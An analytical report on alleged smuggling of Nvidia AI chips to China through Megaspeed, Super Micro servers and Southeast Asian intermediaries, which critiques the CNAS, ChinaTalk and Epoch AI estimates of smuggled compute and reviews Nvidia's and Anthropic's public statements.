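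The most specific allegation concerns a Japanese front company. Farrell reports that Liaw texted Shao in April 2025 to thank him for "bringing big business". Liaw then allegedly told a broker to use the Japanese company to buy more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips, and ship them to Megaspeed. The date is plausible because Megaspeed was making most of its purchases in those weeks, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China in the same weeks.

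A purchase like this could also help explain why Nvidia's count of sales was too low. The server maker would have recorded the sale under a Japanese buyer, so Nvidia would not have listed it under Megaspeed. Malaysian customs records could still list Megaspeed as the importer. But at eight chips per server, 1,000 servers contain 8,000 chips, about a sixth of the shortfall. Several more purchases of this kind, or one of the more ordinary explanations, would be needed to account for the rest.

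Prosecutors also describe an executive called "Owner-1", who stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but allegedly kept a leading role and continued to work with Shao. Farrell notes that this career matches Alice Huang's. If the allegation is true, it supports the Singapore police's view that she had played down her position, and it contradicts Teter.

### What the charges leave open

The indictment is the strongest evidence so far that servers connected with Megaspeed reached China, but it does not account for all of the missing chips. Officials refer to "massive quantities", and press accounts give no total for the Megaspeed servers that crossed the border. Even if the 1,000 servers went to Megaspeed, as alleged, they did not necessarily go on to China. Prosecutors would need freight records, messages or witnesses to show where each batch went next.

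It is also unclear how much of the $2.5 billion in the original case involves Megaspeed. That sum covers purchases by the firm prosecutors called Company-1, and press accounts of the new charges do not identify Company-1 as Megaspeed. A reader therefore cannot subtract the $2.5 billion from Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports, or add the two to estimate national smuggling.

Sun's guilty plea may help prosecutors less with Megaspeed than with the rest of the scheme. He signed his plea agreement in September, before the new charges became public, and the reports of his plea do not show whether he admitted to anything involving Megaspeed. Even Nvidia's count of the chips it saw could be too high if any of the dummy servers that the defendants allegedly set out for inspectors were in a data centre the company visited.

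As of 8 December 2026, neither Nvidia nor Alice Huang had been charged, and Megaspeed was not among the defendants. Federal prosecutors were still investigating Alice Huang's alleged involvement, according to Farrell. Scribner reports that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. Kagi News reports that Nvidia was not the focus of the investigation but had received a subpoena. Nvidia said it was cooperating.

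### Who was right at the time

The New York Times correctly reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought chips on an enormous scale, largely from the American arm of a sanctioned Chinese company. It had good reason to ask whether the chips were going to China, but did not yet have the evidence to answer. Bloomberg was right to report that December a large discrepancy between the customs records and Nvidia's inventory. The later findings about the sales count and the two landlords made that discrepancy more troubling, and the indictment made smuggling a more likely explanation for at least part of it.

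Nvidia was more confident in its November 2025 statement than its staff's observations justified. A month later, it used the more careful word "substantially", but its statement was still hard to check because it did not say how many chips it had found. Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's shareholders may turn out to be formally correct.

Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that there was no clear evidence of violations so far, and asked for credible information. That was a fair position given the public evidence. The Singapore police were similarly careful in February 2026. They did not have enough evidence to charge Alice Huang, and they did not claim that the servers had stayed in Malaysia.

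Claims in 2025 that Megaspeed had smuggled 50,000 chips, or none, were guesses. The customs records did justify an urgent search for the missing servers while they might still have been in Malaysia. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024, but another 17,544 chips arrived in November 2025, and Megaspeed was still not on any US trade restriction list that December.

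## Estimates of the total

Three groups have estimated how many chips smugglers brought into China, including chips that nobody detected. In June 2025, CNAS published an estimate for 2024, which the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended to cover 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI used its own model to estimate the total through the end of 2025.

The table gives their results in H100e. Each cell shows the median, with the 90% interval in brackets. The authors think the true number is as likely to be above the median as below it.

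| | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

All three estimates used Monte Carlo simulation. The researcher chooses a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of sellers, and a computer draws a random value from each range and calculates the total. It repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case), and the spread of the results becomes the interval. The method shows what the researcher's assumptions imply, but not whether they are correct.

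### How CNAS reached 140,000 chips

The main part of the CNAS model is a multiplication:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

The Wall Street Journal had found roughly 70 distributors. CNAS assumed the true number could be half or double that, so it used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 130 chips, which gives 117,000 chips a year, somewhat below the published median.

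The low ends of the ranges give about 8,000 chips a year and the high ends give 1.8 million. Most of that spread comes from sales per seller, where the high estimate is almost 60 times the low one, compared with four times for the number of sellers.

Sales per seller is also the input with the weakest evidence. CNAS put the average in the news reports at about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of its range. At that average, 75 sellers would have moved only 15,000 chips. CNAS went higher because reporters had also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and a few large sellers could easily account for most of the trade. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the median depend heavily on a handful of deals known mainly from brokers' accounts.

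The seller count has a smaller problem. CNAS describes 25 of the Journal's 70 distributors as verified, but the Journal had only been in direct contact with them, which doesn't show that they had any chips.

CNAS also modelled a second route, through operating cloud companies that serve as fronts. It assumed between one and ten of them, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. CNAS gave a 75 per cent chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20 per cent chance that both did, and a 5 per cent chance that its whole framework was wrong.

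CNAS chose those weights because the press had written mostly about small sellers. Since then, the largest allegations have involved big buyers with data-centre space in Southeast Asia, and these cases look much more like the second route. If CNAS ran the model again today, it would probably give that route more weight, which would raise the estimate. But CNAS also warned that it had focused on how smuggling could succeed and had probably underestimated the difficulties.

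CNAS states its confidence inconsistently in the paper. It writes in one passage that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, and in another that a number over 100,000 is "more likely than not". The second wording is right, because a distribution with that median and lower limit gives only about a 60 per cent chance of more than 100,000.

The median estimate had also grown 11-fold in less than two years. In its first study of the subject, CNAS (2023) simulated anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year if smugglers made a concerted effort, with a median of 12,500 for 2024. There was good reason to revise the estimate, because several newspapers had investigated the trade in the meantime, but the change shows how closely the model's results depend on what the press happens to find.

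### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

ChinaTalk estimated China's total AI computing power by adding up four sources, one of which was smuggled chips. For smuggled chips in 2024, it used the CNAS median. For 2025, it ran a similar simulation with higher inputs, because Nvidia had begun to ship the more powerful Blackwell chips and the American restriction on the H20 had given Chinese companies another reason to smuggle.

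ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. ChinaTalk then raised its lower limit on smuggling, and the median rose by 30 per cent to 312,000. ChinaTalk cites this as a sign of how easily one new case can change the estimate. Because the revised estimate takes the case into account, it dates from spring 2026 at the earliest, so Epoch AI's date of April 2025 must be a mistake.

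Two steps in ChinaTalk's arithmetic need correcting. First, it counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as a full H100. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's capacity, so Epoch AI converts the estimate to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

Second, ChinaTalk's interval for the two years together is the sum of the intervals for each year, with a lower bound of 193,500 (17,500 plus 176,000) and an upper bound of 1,345,000 (780,000 plus 565,000). Adding the bounds would be correct only if a very low figure for 2024 always came with a very low figure for 2025. The estimates for the two years share only some assumptions, so a proper 90% interval would be narrower.

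A second ChinaTalk article, by Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. Both articles arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and their authors compared results only after finishing. This agreement gives some support to the overall total, but almost none to the smuggling figure, which is about 16 per cent of it. The first article's total would have been 2.4 million with no smuggling and 3.3 million with twice as much, both well inside its interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

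### Epoch AI's count of alleged cases

Epoch AI estimated total chip diversion in two ways. One estimate starts from chips that left the official supply chain, and the other starts from chips on sale in China.

For the first route, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and news investigations, totalling about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together about 89 per cent of the total. The next largest case involved about 10,000 chips and a company called Aperia. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

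Some of the alleged chips may never have reached China, so the model reduces the total before scaling it up. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed did. It also assumes the reports in general are about 80 per cent accurate.

With the middle of each range, the calculation goes roughly like this:

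1. Three-quarters of the Super Micro total is about 106,000 H100e.
2. Half of the Megaspeed total is about 56,000.
3. The remaining ten cases add about 30,000, for a sum of 191,000.
4. At 80 per cent accuracy, that leaves 153,000.

The last step is to divide by the detection rate. If the public cases amount to a quarter of the trade, the whole trade is four times as large as those cases. Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent. The table shows the result for each of these rates. The middle column starts from all 282,000 H100e and applies only the 80 per cent accuracy factor, and the last column starts from the 153,000.

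| Detection rate | All alleged chips, at 80% accuracy | After the reductions for Super Micro and Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The estimate in each column changes by a factor of eight even though the evidence about the chips stays the same. The last column is close to Epoch AI's published estimate for this route, which has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is wide mostly because the detection rate is uncertain, though uncertainty about the cases also contributes.

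Epoch AI gives this crucial range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text, but as 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent, in a footnote. The footnote probably describes the model, because 24.5 is the geometric mean of 10 and 60. With 60 per cent as the highest rate, the bottom figure in the last column would be 255,000 instead of 190,000.

### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its estimate of the rate on other crimes, citing evidence that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It considers these closer comparisons than drug smuggling, because chip smugglers deceive sellers with false paperwork. It also points out that detecting a scheme is easier than stopping a shipment. Customs officers have one chance to intercept a parcel of drugs, but when investigators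 catch a company that has smuggled servers for two years, they can find all the earlier deliveries in its records.

That second argument is good, and the Super Micro case fits it. The comparison with tax is weaker. A tax office receives a return from every taxpayer and can audit some of them at random, which lets it estimate the share of evasion that normal enforcement misses. BIS received no application for most sales to Southeast Asia before November 2026 and doesn't choose its inspections at random. These differences suggest a detection rate below 25 per cent. But a scheme worth billions of dollars has to get past the compliance staff of a large American server maker and perhaps Nvidia's inspectors too, so investigators may find well over a quarter of the largest schemes.

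If 153,000 H100e is a quarter of the total, about 460,000 remain undetected. That could come from three more schemes as large as the alleged Super Micro one, or about 260 the size of Hao Global's. Three more schemes as large as Super Micro's seem hard to hide for long. Hundreds of medium-sized ones would be easier to miss, though they would need many willing suppliers.

The rate also depends on when it is measured, because cases come out late. The share of 2025 smuggling that was public in April 2026 is lower than the share that will be public in 2028. If the rate was about 25 per cent, new cases about shipments from 2024 and 2025 should keep appearing for years. A few have appeared since April 2026, including the Keelung prosecution and a $300 million case in California, but in Epoch AI's units they add up to perhaps 20,000 H100e, even if every server reached China by the end of 2025. Too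 little time has passed to conclude much from this, though several years with few new cases would be a reason to raise the rate and lower the estimate.

### The resale market

Epoch AI's second method revises the CNAS model. It keeps the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters counted them. Sales per seller again range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 restriction in 2025, Epoch AI raises the upper limit to 40,000 a year to allow for sellers as large as Gate of the Era, the Anhui company in the Financial Times investigation.

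Some users arrange imports themselves, so their chips never go through a broker. Epoch AI assumes that brokers handle about 82 per cent of the trade, with an interval of 57 to 96 per cent. If brokers sold 100 chips, the total would be about 122 at 82 per cent and 175 at 57 per cent.

Epoch AI puts the share of diverted chips that go through middlemen at 82 per cent, partly because every known case of diversion involved them. But middlemen advertise, talk to reporters and get arrested, so they would appear in nearly every known case even if large companies were quietly importing half the chips themselves. Epoch AI acknowledges that reporters find it harder to learn about these direct imports. If the true share is lower than 82 per cent, this method underestimates the total.

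The resale route gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### What averaging does

Epoch AI combined the routes by repeatedly drawing a random result from each and averaging the two, with somewhat more weight on the diversion route. Averaging the two medians with the same weights should give a little less than 615,000, but the published median is 660,000.

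The difference arises because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, which pull an average up more than low values pull it down. Suppose each route was equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million. Each would have a median of 500,000, but the averages of the nine equally likely pairs of results would have a median of 650,000.

Averaging also makes extreme answers rarer. In the example, each route gives 300,000 a third of the time, but the average is that low only when both routes give 300,000, which happens one time in nine. Likewise, the combined interval starts at 290,000, although the separate intervals start at 180,000 and 230,000.

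This narrowing is justified if the errors in the two routes are unrelated. The model seems to assume they are, since independent draws with about 60 per cent of the weight on diversion reproduce the published median and interval almost exactly. But five of the 12 cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and the same newspaper investigations influence both routes. If the two routes tend to be wrong in the same direction, the interval should be wider.

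Someone who thinks that one of the two routes is roughly right, but doesn't know which, would instead combine them by drawing half of the results from each, without averaging. A rough calculation from the published figures then gives a median of about 600,000 and an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

Averaging the two routes matters most at the low end, which people are likely to quote as a safe minimum. Epoch AI writes that it is "almost certain" that the true total is higher than 300,000, but this near-certainty comes mainly from the averaging. The diversion route alone gives roughly a one in five chance that the total is lower than that, and the resale route alone gives about one in nine.

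### Counting the same chips twice

Two cases account for 89 per cent of the alleged chips, so the total depends heavily on whether they overlap. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that Megaspeed and the firm prosecutors call Company-1 appeared to be different companies, and that Megaspeed's suppliers were reportedly Aivres and Nvidia rather than Super Micro. But Oreskovic writes that the indictment of 8 December "appears to connect" the two cases.

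A connection between the cases doesn't mean that the estimate counts any chip twice. Double counting would occur only if a server included in the $2.5 billion of Super Micro sales to Company-1 also contained some of the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed.

The indictment supports the view that these are two companies. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which was written with AI tools from Justice Department and Associated Press material, Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it could not pass the compliance checks. But Company-1 was still a customer that August, when Super Micro audited it.

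The public accounts describe only one transaction, an order for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company. Farrell reports that the servers were to go to Megaspeed. The Japanese firm isn't Company-1, which prosecutors place in Southeast Asia, so these servers probably aren't part of the $2.5 billion. If they are, and they are also among Megaspeed's missing chips, the total counts about 8,000 chips twice. Those chips would amount to 8,000 H100e if they were all H100s and about 20,000 if they were all B200s, or 3 to 7 per cent of the alleged total.

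The overlap could be larger if Company-1 passed servers to Megaspeed, or if both supplied the same customers in China through Shao, who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, worked for Megaspeed and its customers. The overlap can't exceed Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e, the smaller of the two totals.

The table shows how much these possibilities would change the simplified calculation above, at a detection rate of 25 per cent.

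| Assumption | Alleged total (H100e) | Estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap, half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 282,000 | 610,000 |
| The 1,000 servers appear in both cases | 262,000–274,000 | 580,000–600,000 |
| All of Megaspeed's missing chips are also in the Super Micro total | 171,000 | 430,000 |
| No overlap, all of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China | 282,000 | 790,000 |

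The last row is included because the indictment could move the estimate in either direction. It makes some double counting more plausible, which would lower the estimate. But it also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, which would raise the estimate, because the model had allowed for the possibility that none of them did. It's unclear which effect is larger. Even the most extreme overlap lowers the estimate by only about 30 per cent, much less than raising the detection rate from 25 to 80 per cent does.

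The number of missing Megaspeed chips is uncertain. Epoch AI calculated its figure of 50,000 by subtracting the 86,000 chips that Nvidia had reportedly "cataloged" across Megaspeed's sites from the 136,000 imported. If the 86,000 was instead Nvidia's low count of sales, some of the other 50,000 could have been running in Malaysia all along.

### Why the estimates agree

The three estimates look similar. In chips rather than H100e, the medians for 2024 are 136,000 (CNAS) and 169,000 (Epoch AI), and the medians for 2025 are 216,000 (ChinaTalk) and 280,000 (Epoch AI). Epoch AI notes that each group's median lies well within the others' intervals.

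The agreement between the estimates is weak confirmation because they share many inputs. ChinaTalk uses CNAS's figure for 2024. Epoch AI's resale-based estimate uses CNAS's range for the number of sellers in 2024 and nearly the same range for their sales. Both 2025 estimates use the Financial Times investigation and the Super Micro indictment. If the Journal's 70 distributors were 20 firms with several online shops each, all three estimates would be too high. Epoch AI also thanks the people who made the other two estimates for their feedback, which is good practice but another reason not to treat the three as independent.

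The intervals are also so wide that disagreement between estimates would be hard to notice. A later estimate for 2024 of either 20,000 or 700,000 chips would still have fallen inside the CNAS interval.

Agreement between Epoch AI's two routes is more informative, because the diversion route relies mostly on indictments and the Megaspeed investigation rather than seller counts. The diversion route's median of 530,000 is about three-quarters of the resale median. But the diversion route would have given about 1.5 million with a detection rate of 10 per cent, or about 190,000 with a rate of 80 per cent, and neither figure would have clearly contradicted the resale route. The agreement therefore does little to support the choice of 25 per cent as the detection rate.

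Later estimates can seem to confirm earlier ones while covering different things. The CNAS co-author Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's figures put the same combination at 52 per cent, but remote access accounts for more than two-thirds of that. Epoch AI states that smuggled chips are about a third of China's computing power, a figure that excludes remote access. Quoting "almost half" as the smuggled share overstates it, because that estimate includes remote access.

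### A gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on brokers or indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

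Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, because the sender has to hide the destination from Malaysian and American officials, but the importer breaks no Chinese law by declaring the servers truthfully when they arrive. This method can also detect shipments that C4ADS missed, because it doesn't depend on a form naming the chip model.

The pattern could also have innocent explanations. China may record where goods originally came from, while Malaysia records the next stop, so a server that travels through Singapore could appear in only one country's figures. The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, and some of the servers may contain no controlled chips. Juniewicz therefore says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling.

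If the whole gap were smuggled AI servers, it would represent about 130,000 H100e at $25,000 each, or about 180,000 at the price that Epoch AI's Super Micro figures imply. That is a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000. A large trade through one country makes totals of only a few tens of thousands harder to believe. The gap doesn't help much in choosing between 300,000 and 1 million, because nobody knows what share of all smuggled chips goes through Malaysia. Adding it to the alleged cases could also count some chips twice, since Megaspeed's missing chips were imported into Malaysia and Indonesia and may be part of the gap.

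### What would narrow the range

More indictments would improve the list of cases, but they would not show how much diversion remains hidden. Researchers need a way to measure the detection rate to estimate that amount.

Investigators could estimate the detection rate by comparing serial numbers from two sources, a method that biologists use to count fish. If they recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 controlled servers seen in China, in repair shops, resale photographs and data centres, and 250 matched servers from schemes that were already public, the detection rate would be about 25 per cent. The sample would have to be reasonably representative, which is difficult because large AI developers' servers seldom pass through repair shops. Copied serial numbers would also cause errors. Even so, a rough rate measured from actual chips would be better than one borrowed from tax evasion.

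Random inspections could produce an estimate without relying on evidence from the Chinese market. If BIS chose data centres in Southeast Asia at random and tested a sample of servers in each, the share missing would be an estimate for the whole region. Inspectors would first need to know how many servers each site should have. They could get this from a reporting rule that CNAS drafted in 2025, under which an owner who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to give BIS their serial numbers, the new owner and the new address. CNAS also argues that software for checking chips' locations would provide data on the scale of smuggling.

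Real sales figures would improve the resale estimate most. The estimate now relies on a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, which comes from a few newspaper interviews. Sales records from even ten brokers, either seized in an investigation or leaked, could replace that range.

Liaw's trial may also help. Prosecutors have so far valued the servers that reached China at $510 million, while Epoch AI assumes at least $1.25 billion. If shipping records presented in court supported only the lower figure, the Super Micro contribution would fall from about 106,000 H100e to 29,000, and the simplified estimate at a 25 per cent detection rate from 610,000 to about 370,000.

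## What companies said about diversion

Companies that make, sell or use AI chips have records that outside researchers have never seen, so their public statements could be useful evidence about diversion. They also stand to gain or lose a lot of money from the export rules. In 2025 Nvidia said there was no evidence of diversion, and in December 2026 its chief executive told the Senate that smuggling was happening. Anthropic, an American AI developer that wanted stricter controls, illustrated its case with two customs seizures that apparently involved no AI chips.

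### "No evidence" in May 2025

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted by Fortune, in an interview in Taipei on 17 May 2025. The interview was reported in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). Huang also said that Nvidia's customers knew the rules and monitored themselves. To support his claim, he said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs "nearly two tons". He added that nobody would be putting one "in your pocket or your backpack anytime soon", according to a Reuters story republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

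The denial came at a convenient time for Nvidia. The Trump administration had just decided to cancel the AI Diffusion Rule, which was meant to stop chips being diverted to China through third countries. Nvidia was also seeking licences to sell to China that year.

There was already plenty of public evidence of diversion. Two American newspapers had investigated the Chinese market in 2024, and one of them had seen proof of a $103 million shipment. Singapore had charged three men in February 2025. Nvidia also had private reasons for doubt. It had reportedly asked Super Micro and Dell in 2024 to check on their customers in Southeast Asia, and Huang has since testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed. In May 2025, possibly after the interview, the Commerce Department also asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records.

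Huang's claim was wrong because it covered "any" diversion. He could have defended a narrower claim, such as that no American court had yet convicted anyone of smuggling AI chips, or that Nvidia had not caught any of its direct customers diverting them.

Huang's argument about weight did not apply to most of the cases known by then, which involved single cards or servers with eight chips. The two-ton machine he described is a rack with up to 72 chips. Smugglers can also hire a freight company to move heavy equipment. The $510 million worth of Super Micro servers in the New York indictment allegedly travelled that way in the three weeks or so before Huang spoke, though there is no public sign that Nvidia knew of those shipments. In November 2026, news reports said that a whole rack of the kind Huang described was in Shanghai.

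### How the answer changed

The table sets Nvidia's main statements beside what the company already knew or could have read in the news.

| Date | Statement by Nvidia or Jensen Huang | Known by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2025 | Stories of chips smuggled with lobsters are "tall tales" | Newspaper investigations; Singapore charges; US inquiry into Megaspeed |
| 17 May 2025 | "No evidence of any AI chip diversion" | The same |
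| July 2025 | Building data centres from smuggled products is "a losing proposition" | Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June |
| Mid-November 2025 | Megaspeed's chips "are where they are supposed to be" | Megaspeed had kept some boxes closed to Nvidia's staff |
| 20 November 2025 | No diversion overseas, as Bloomberg summarised Huang's remarks | US arrests over exports to China, announced that day |
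| December 2025 | Smuggling of Blackwells to DeepSeek "seems far-fetched" | A Texas businessman's guilty plea, announced that month |
| 24 June 2026 | Smuggled data centres are a dead end | Super Micro indictment |
| 1 December 2026 | Megaspeed did not divert chips, "to the best of my knowledge" | Guilty plea by Super Micro's "fixer"; confirmed criminal investigation of Megaspeed |
| 3 December 2026 | "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" | The same |

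The November 2025 denial is harder to excuse than the one in May. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited it in a letter to Nvidia's board published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Her footnotes date both the Bloomberg video and the Justice Department's announcement of arrests in the Florida case to 20 November. Huang may have spoken before the announcement, but Nvidia had already been refusing to supply Megaspeed for five months, at least partly because of a failed inspection. Huang told senators that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia's staff "to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman.

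Accounts of the testimony differ on when Huang began to doubt Megaspeed. NPR reports that he knew of the US investigation in 2024, while The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Both could be accurate if he knew about the investigation but didn't take it seriously until the inspection. Either way, he had grounds for suspicion before November 2025.

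Nvidia's replies to individual news reports were usually more careful than Huang's general claims. Its July 2025 reply to the Financial Times, for example, called smuggled systems a bad investment but did not dispute any contract. Huang repeated the argument to shareholders in June 2026, saying that large data centres need "continuing support", which smugglers can't get from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026). A warning like that makes little sense unless somebody is smuggling, so Nvidia had in effect conceded that smuggling was happening well before the Senate hearing.

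### Under oath

In June 2026, Huang turned down an invitation to testify to the Senate Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. House members questioned him under oath for 11 hours on 1 December.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), interviewers asked Huang several times whether he stood by his 2025 denial, but he would not answer and pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. The document is from the committee's Republican majority, but its top Democrat, Gregory Meeks, gave a similar account. According to Gioino, Meeks said that Huang now agreed some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

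Huang also changed his wording about Megaspeed. In his prepared statement of 1 December, he wrote that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". On 3 December he wrote only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting them. In the first statement he also wrote that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. He left that sentence out of the second statement but made the claim aloud at the hearing.

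At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Warren accused Huang of having lied in 2025. "It was not a lie," he replied. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." He also said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). His reply about Megaspeed concerns one customer, whereas his 2025 denial covered every AI chip. The public record shows that the denial was wrong and that he had been given reasons to check, but it doesn't show whether he knew in May 2025 that it was false, so it can't establish whether he lied.

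It may stay hard to establish what Huang knew. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists testimony that he routinely deletes his messages. It also counts 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". Many questions were about his private life and his security clearance, so these totals are less informative than the specific questions he could not answer. He could not tell the House how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Two days later he gave senators a reason for stopping, which he may have remembered or been told in the meantime.

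### How legislators reacted

Members of both parties used the denials against Nvidia before the hearings. Warren and the Republican senator Jim Banks cited them in March 2026, after the Super Micro charges. In June, Warren asked Nvidia's audit committee what records it had received to support Huang's claim of "no evidence". The answer would show whether anybody had checked the claim before he made it.

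After the admission, the Democratic senator Catherine Cortez Masto said she did not know whether she was looking at "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". The Republican chairmen in the House also used the phrase "willful blindness". Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors, according to Mollman and Feldman, and the Banking Committee authorised one for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December. In the transcript published by Hendrix, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight".

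Some of the criticism was also careless. Warren told the hearing that Huang had been "swearing there was no evidence" of smuggling, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). The House majority notes that he was not under oath in 2025, so she was mistaken if she meant "swearing" literally.

On 11 June, Warren asked Mr. Feith, who had served on President Trump's National Security Council until 2025, how concerned the country should be about the chips reaching the wrong hands. "I think, very worried," he said, citing military use and domestic repression (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

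### The customers' customers

Huang's main defence is that Nvidia cannot see where its chips go once server makers have bought them. "Along the path there are sources of leakages", he told Scott.

Much of this is true. The Japanese front company that allegedly bought servers for Megaspeed would have hidden the real customer from Nvidia. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived the server maker's auditors, who were one step closer to the buyer than Nvidia was.

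Nvidia also says that the US government never formally warned it about Megaspeed. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia says it had received no "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia blocked Megaspeed anyway. Meeks took the claim seriously and asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its concerns. Scott has asked Lutnick for a list of all "is informed" letters sent since January 2025, which should show whether Nvidia got one.

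But Nvidia could learn more about its customers' customers, at least the large ones, than the defence suggests. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Nvidia's staff had walked through its data centres. In Taiwan, Nvidia vetted buyers and required site inspections for larger orders.

The defence also undercuts the 2025 denials. If Nvidia could not see where its chips went after the first sale, its lack of evidence that they had gone to China would have meant very little, because it would have had none whether the smuggling was large or small. Huang's remark that customers monitored themselves suggests that Nvidia was partly relying on the word of the customers it needed to check.

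### Baby bumps and live lobsters

Anthropic's claims deserve the same scrutiny. On 29 April 2025 it sent the Commerce Department a submission, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), supporting the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic wrote that smugglers had got around export controls by "hiding processors in prosthetic baby bumps" and "packing GPUs alongside live lobsters". It repeated both stories the next day in a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).

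Nvidia responded on 1 May, telling CNBC that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia claims, Chinese smugglers have used live lobsters*. Anthropic replied that it "stands by" its submission, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Smuggling*.

Both seizures happened. On 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman wearing a false belly as she crossed from Macau to Zhuhai. They found 202 processors and nine smartphones, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). But Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identifies the processors as Intel's Alder Lake, ordinary chips for personal computers. The American controls on AI chips did not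 cover them. She may have been avoiding import tax, the usual reason for smuggling iPhones on that route.

On 28 April 2023, Hong Kong Customs (2023) stopped a car leaving the city that the driver had declared empty. Officers found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot. Lilly's *Smuggler Tries Hiding NVIDIA GPUs With Live Lobsters* identified the cards from the customs photograph as Nvidia's Quadro K2200, a 2014 workstation graphics card with 4 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100. Lilly found used ones on sale for $45 or less, so all 70 might have fetched about $3,150, roughly an eighth of the price of one H100.

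Hong Kong Customs valued the cards and lobsters together at $600,000, meaning Hong Kong dollars (about US$77,000). Lilly repeats the figure without converting it, which makes the goods look almost eight times as valuable as Customs estimated.

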